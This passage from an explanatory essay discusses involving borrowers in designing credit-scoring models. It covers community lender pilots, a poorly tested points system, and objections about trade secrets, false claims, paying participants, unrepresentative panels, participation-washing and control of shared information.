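Beneficial State Foundation, a US nonprofit that Neel runs, has worked with more conventional lenders. In 2021 it began monthly meetings of more than 100 lenders, community organisations, advocates and researchers, according to CapNexus. A pilot with 20 lenders followed in 2023. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Changing Underwriting Rules for Racial Justice* lists five banks and three credit unions among them, and most of the rest were community development lenders.

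Beneficial State Foundation (2026) and Stratyfy, which supplied the software, announced that one lender, BetterFi, had increased approvals in communities of colour by 21%. BetterFi was also entering rural markets, so part of the increase may have come from extra applicants. Four lenders are continuing for another year. The two organisations say the pilot showed that lenders can expand safely, but they give no repayment figures and don't separate the effect of community advice from that of the software.

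A well-meant score can easily go without a proper test, as an older attempt shows. In Safnet's *Constructing Just Algorithms*, a software engineer recalls building a points system with the founder of a nonprofit lender that served women and minorities. They adjusted the points until as many successful past borrowers as possible would have passed, but a system that approved everyone would have done perfectly on that measure. They also needed to check how many defaulters would have passed, and to test the final version on borrowers they hadn't used to set the points. The engineer acknowledges that the check was not rigorous.

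Community lenders have shown that borrowers' peers can write lending criteria and choose whom to fund, but they haven't published the evidence needed to tell whether those criteria predict repayment better than ordinary ones. They also lend small sums, often at low interest and with donated money, so their methods may not suit a fintech that decides thousands of applications a day. The fintech could more easily use what community lenders know about when particular data mislead.

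### Objections to involving borrowers

**Trade secrets.** *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists intellectual property among the reasons companies avoid long partnerships with participants. But the people in the handset example only had to know that irregular top-ups counted against borrowers, not the weights or the cutoff. Sharing only this kind of information works less well when a model forms its own variables from raw transactions. The lender could instead show participants invented customers with the model's predictions and ask which predictions look wrong.

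Once people learn that sharing a handset helps, some will falsely claim to share one. The lender can calculate how many false claims it can tolerate. In the example, 60 of the 100 people who use a phone alone could lie before the default rate among those approved reached 10%, assuming the liars default as often as the rest of the 100. If that many lied, the lender would need a better question. It can't rely on secrecy, because borrowers already trade theories about what apps reward.

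Sloane and colleagues argue that companies should treat participation as work, which means getting people's consent, letting them opt out and paying them. Paying twelve people $30 an hour for three two-hour sessions would cost $2,160. The corrected top-up variable earns the lender $3,000 for every 200 applicants with irregular top-ups, so one confirmed failure mode could cover the payments, but not the staff time. Pay shouldn't depend on whether the records support a participant's account, because that would discourage people from giving accounts they're unsure of. Taking part shouldn't affect anyone's own loan application.

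**Unrepresentative panels.** *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) points out that the people organisers miss are typically the worst off. They may have little free time, read poorly or not belong to the right networks. The panel needn't mirror the population, because one person can report a failure mode and the lender can then use repayment records to check how common it is. But the lender won't test for a failure that nobody reports, so it should recruit people for their circumstances, such as sharing a phone, and ask debt advisers about clients who won't join.

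Birhane and colleagues also warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power. A woman may not say in front of her husband that he controls the phone, so separate sessions for women would help.

Participants might disagree about whether phone sharing or casual work causes irregular top-ups, and the lender can test both explanations. Other disagreements are about values. Some people may object to any question about who uses their phone, because the answer reveals something about their marriage. Default rates can't settle that objection, so the lender should record it, make the question optional and tell participants who made the final decision and why.

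Sloane and colleagues call involvement that mainly makes a project look good "participation-washing". They note that when cities require workshops before approving building projects, the experts may ignore what people say. A lender could guard against this by agreeing in writing, before the first session, to test participants' claims wherever it can and to answer every claim by a fixed date. It could also let the panel suspend a new variable until testing is finished. That would give participants some control over when the variable is introduced, though the lender would still choose which loans to make.

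The agreement should also cover what participants reveal. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, then set rules to keep control of the recordings and stop companies from taking them. Borrowers could insist that the lender use what they tell it only to check its model, and never to decide how hard to press people who fall behind on payments.

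A panel can't give permission for everyone else. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private companies is no substitute for democratic decisions. Even if 12 panel members agree that a lender may read text messages, other applicants still need the protection of privacy law.
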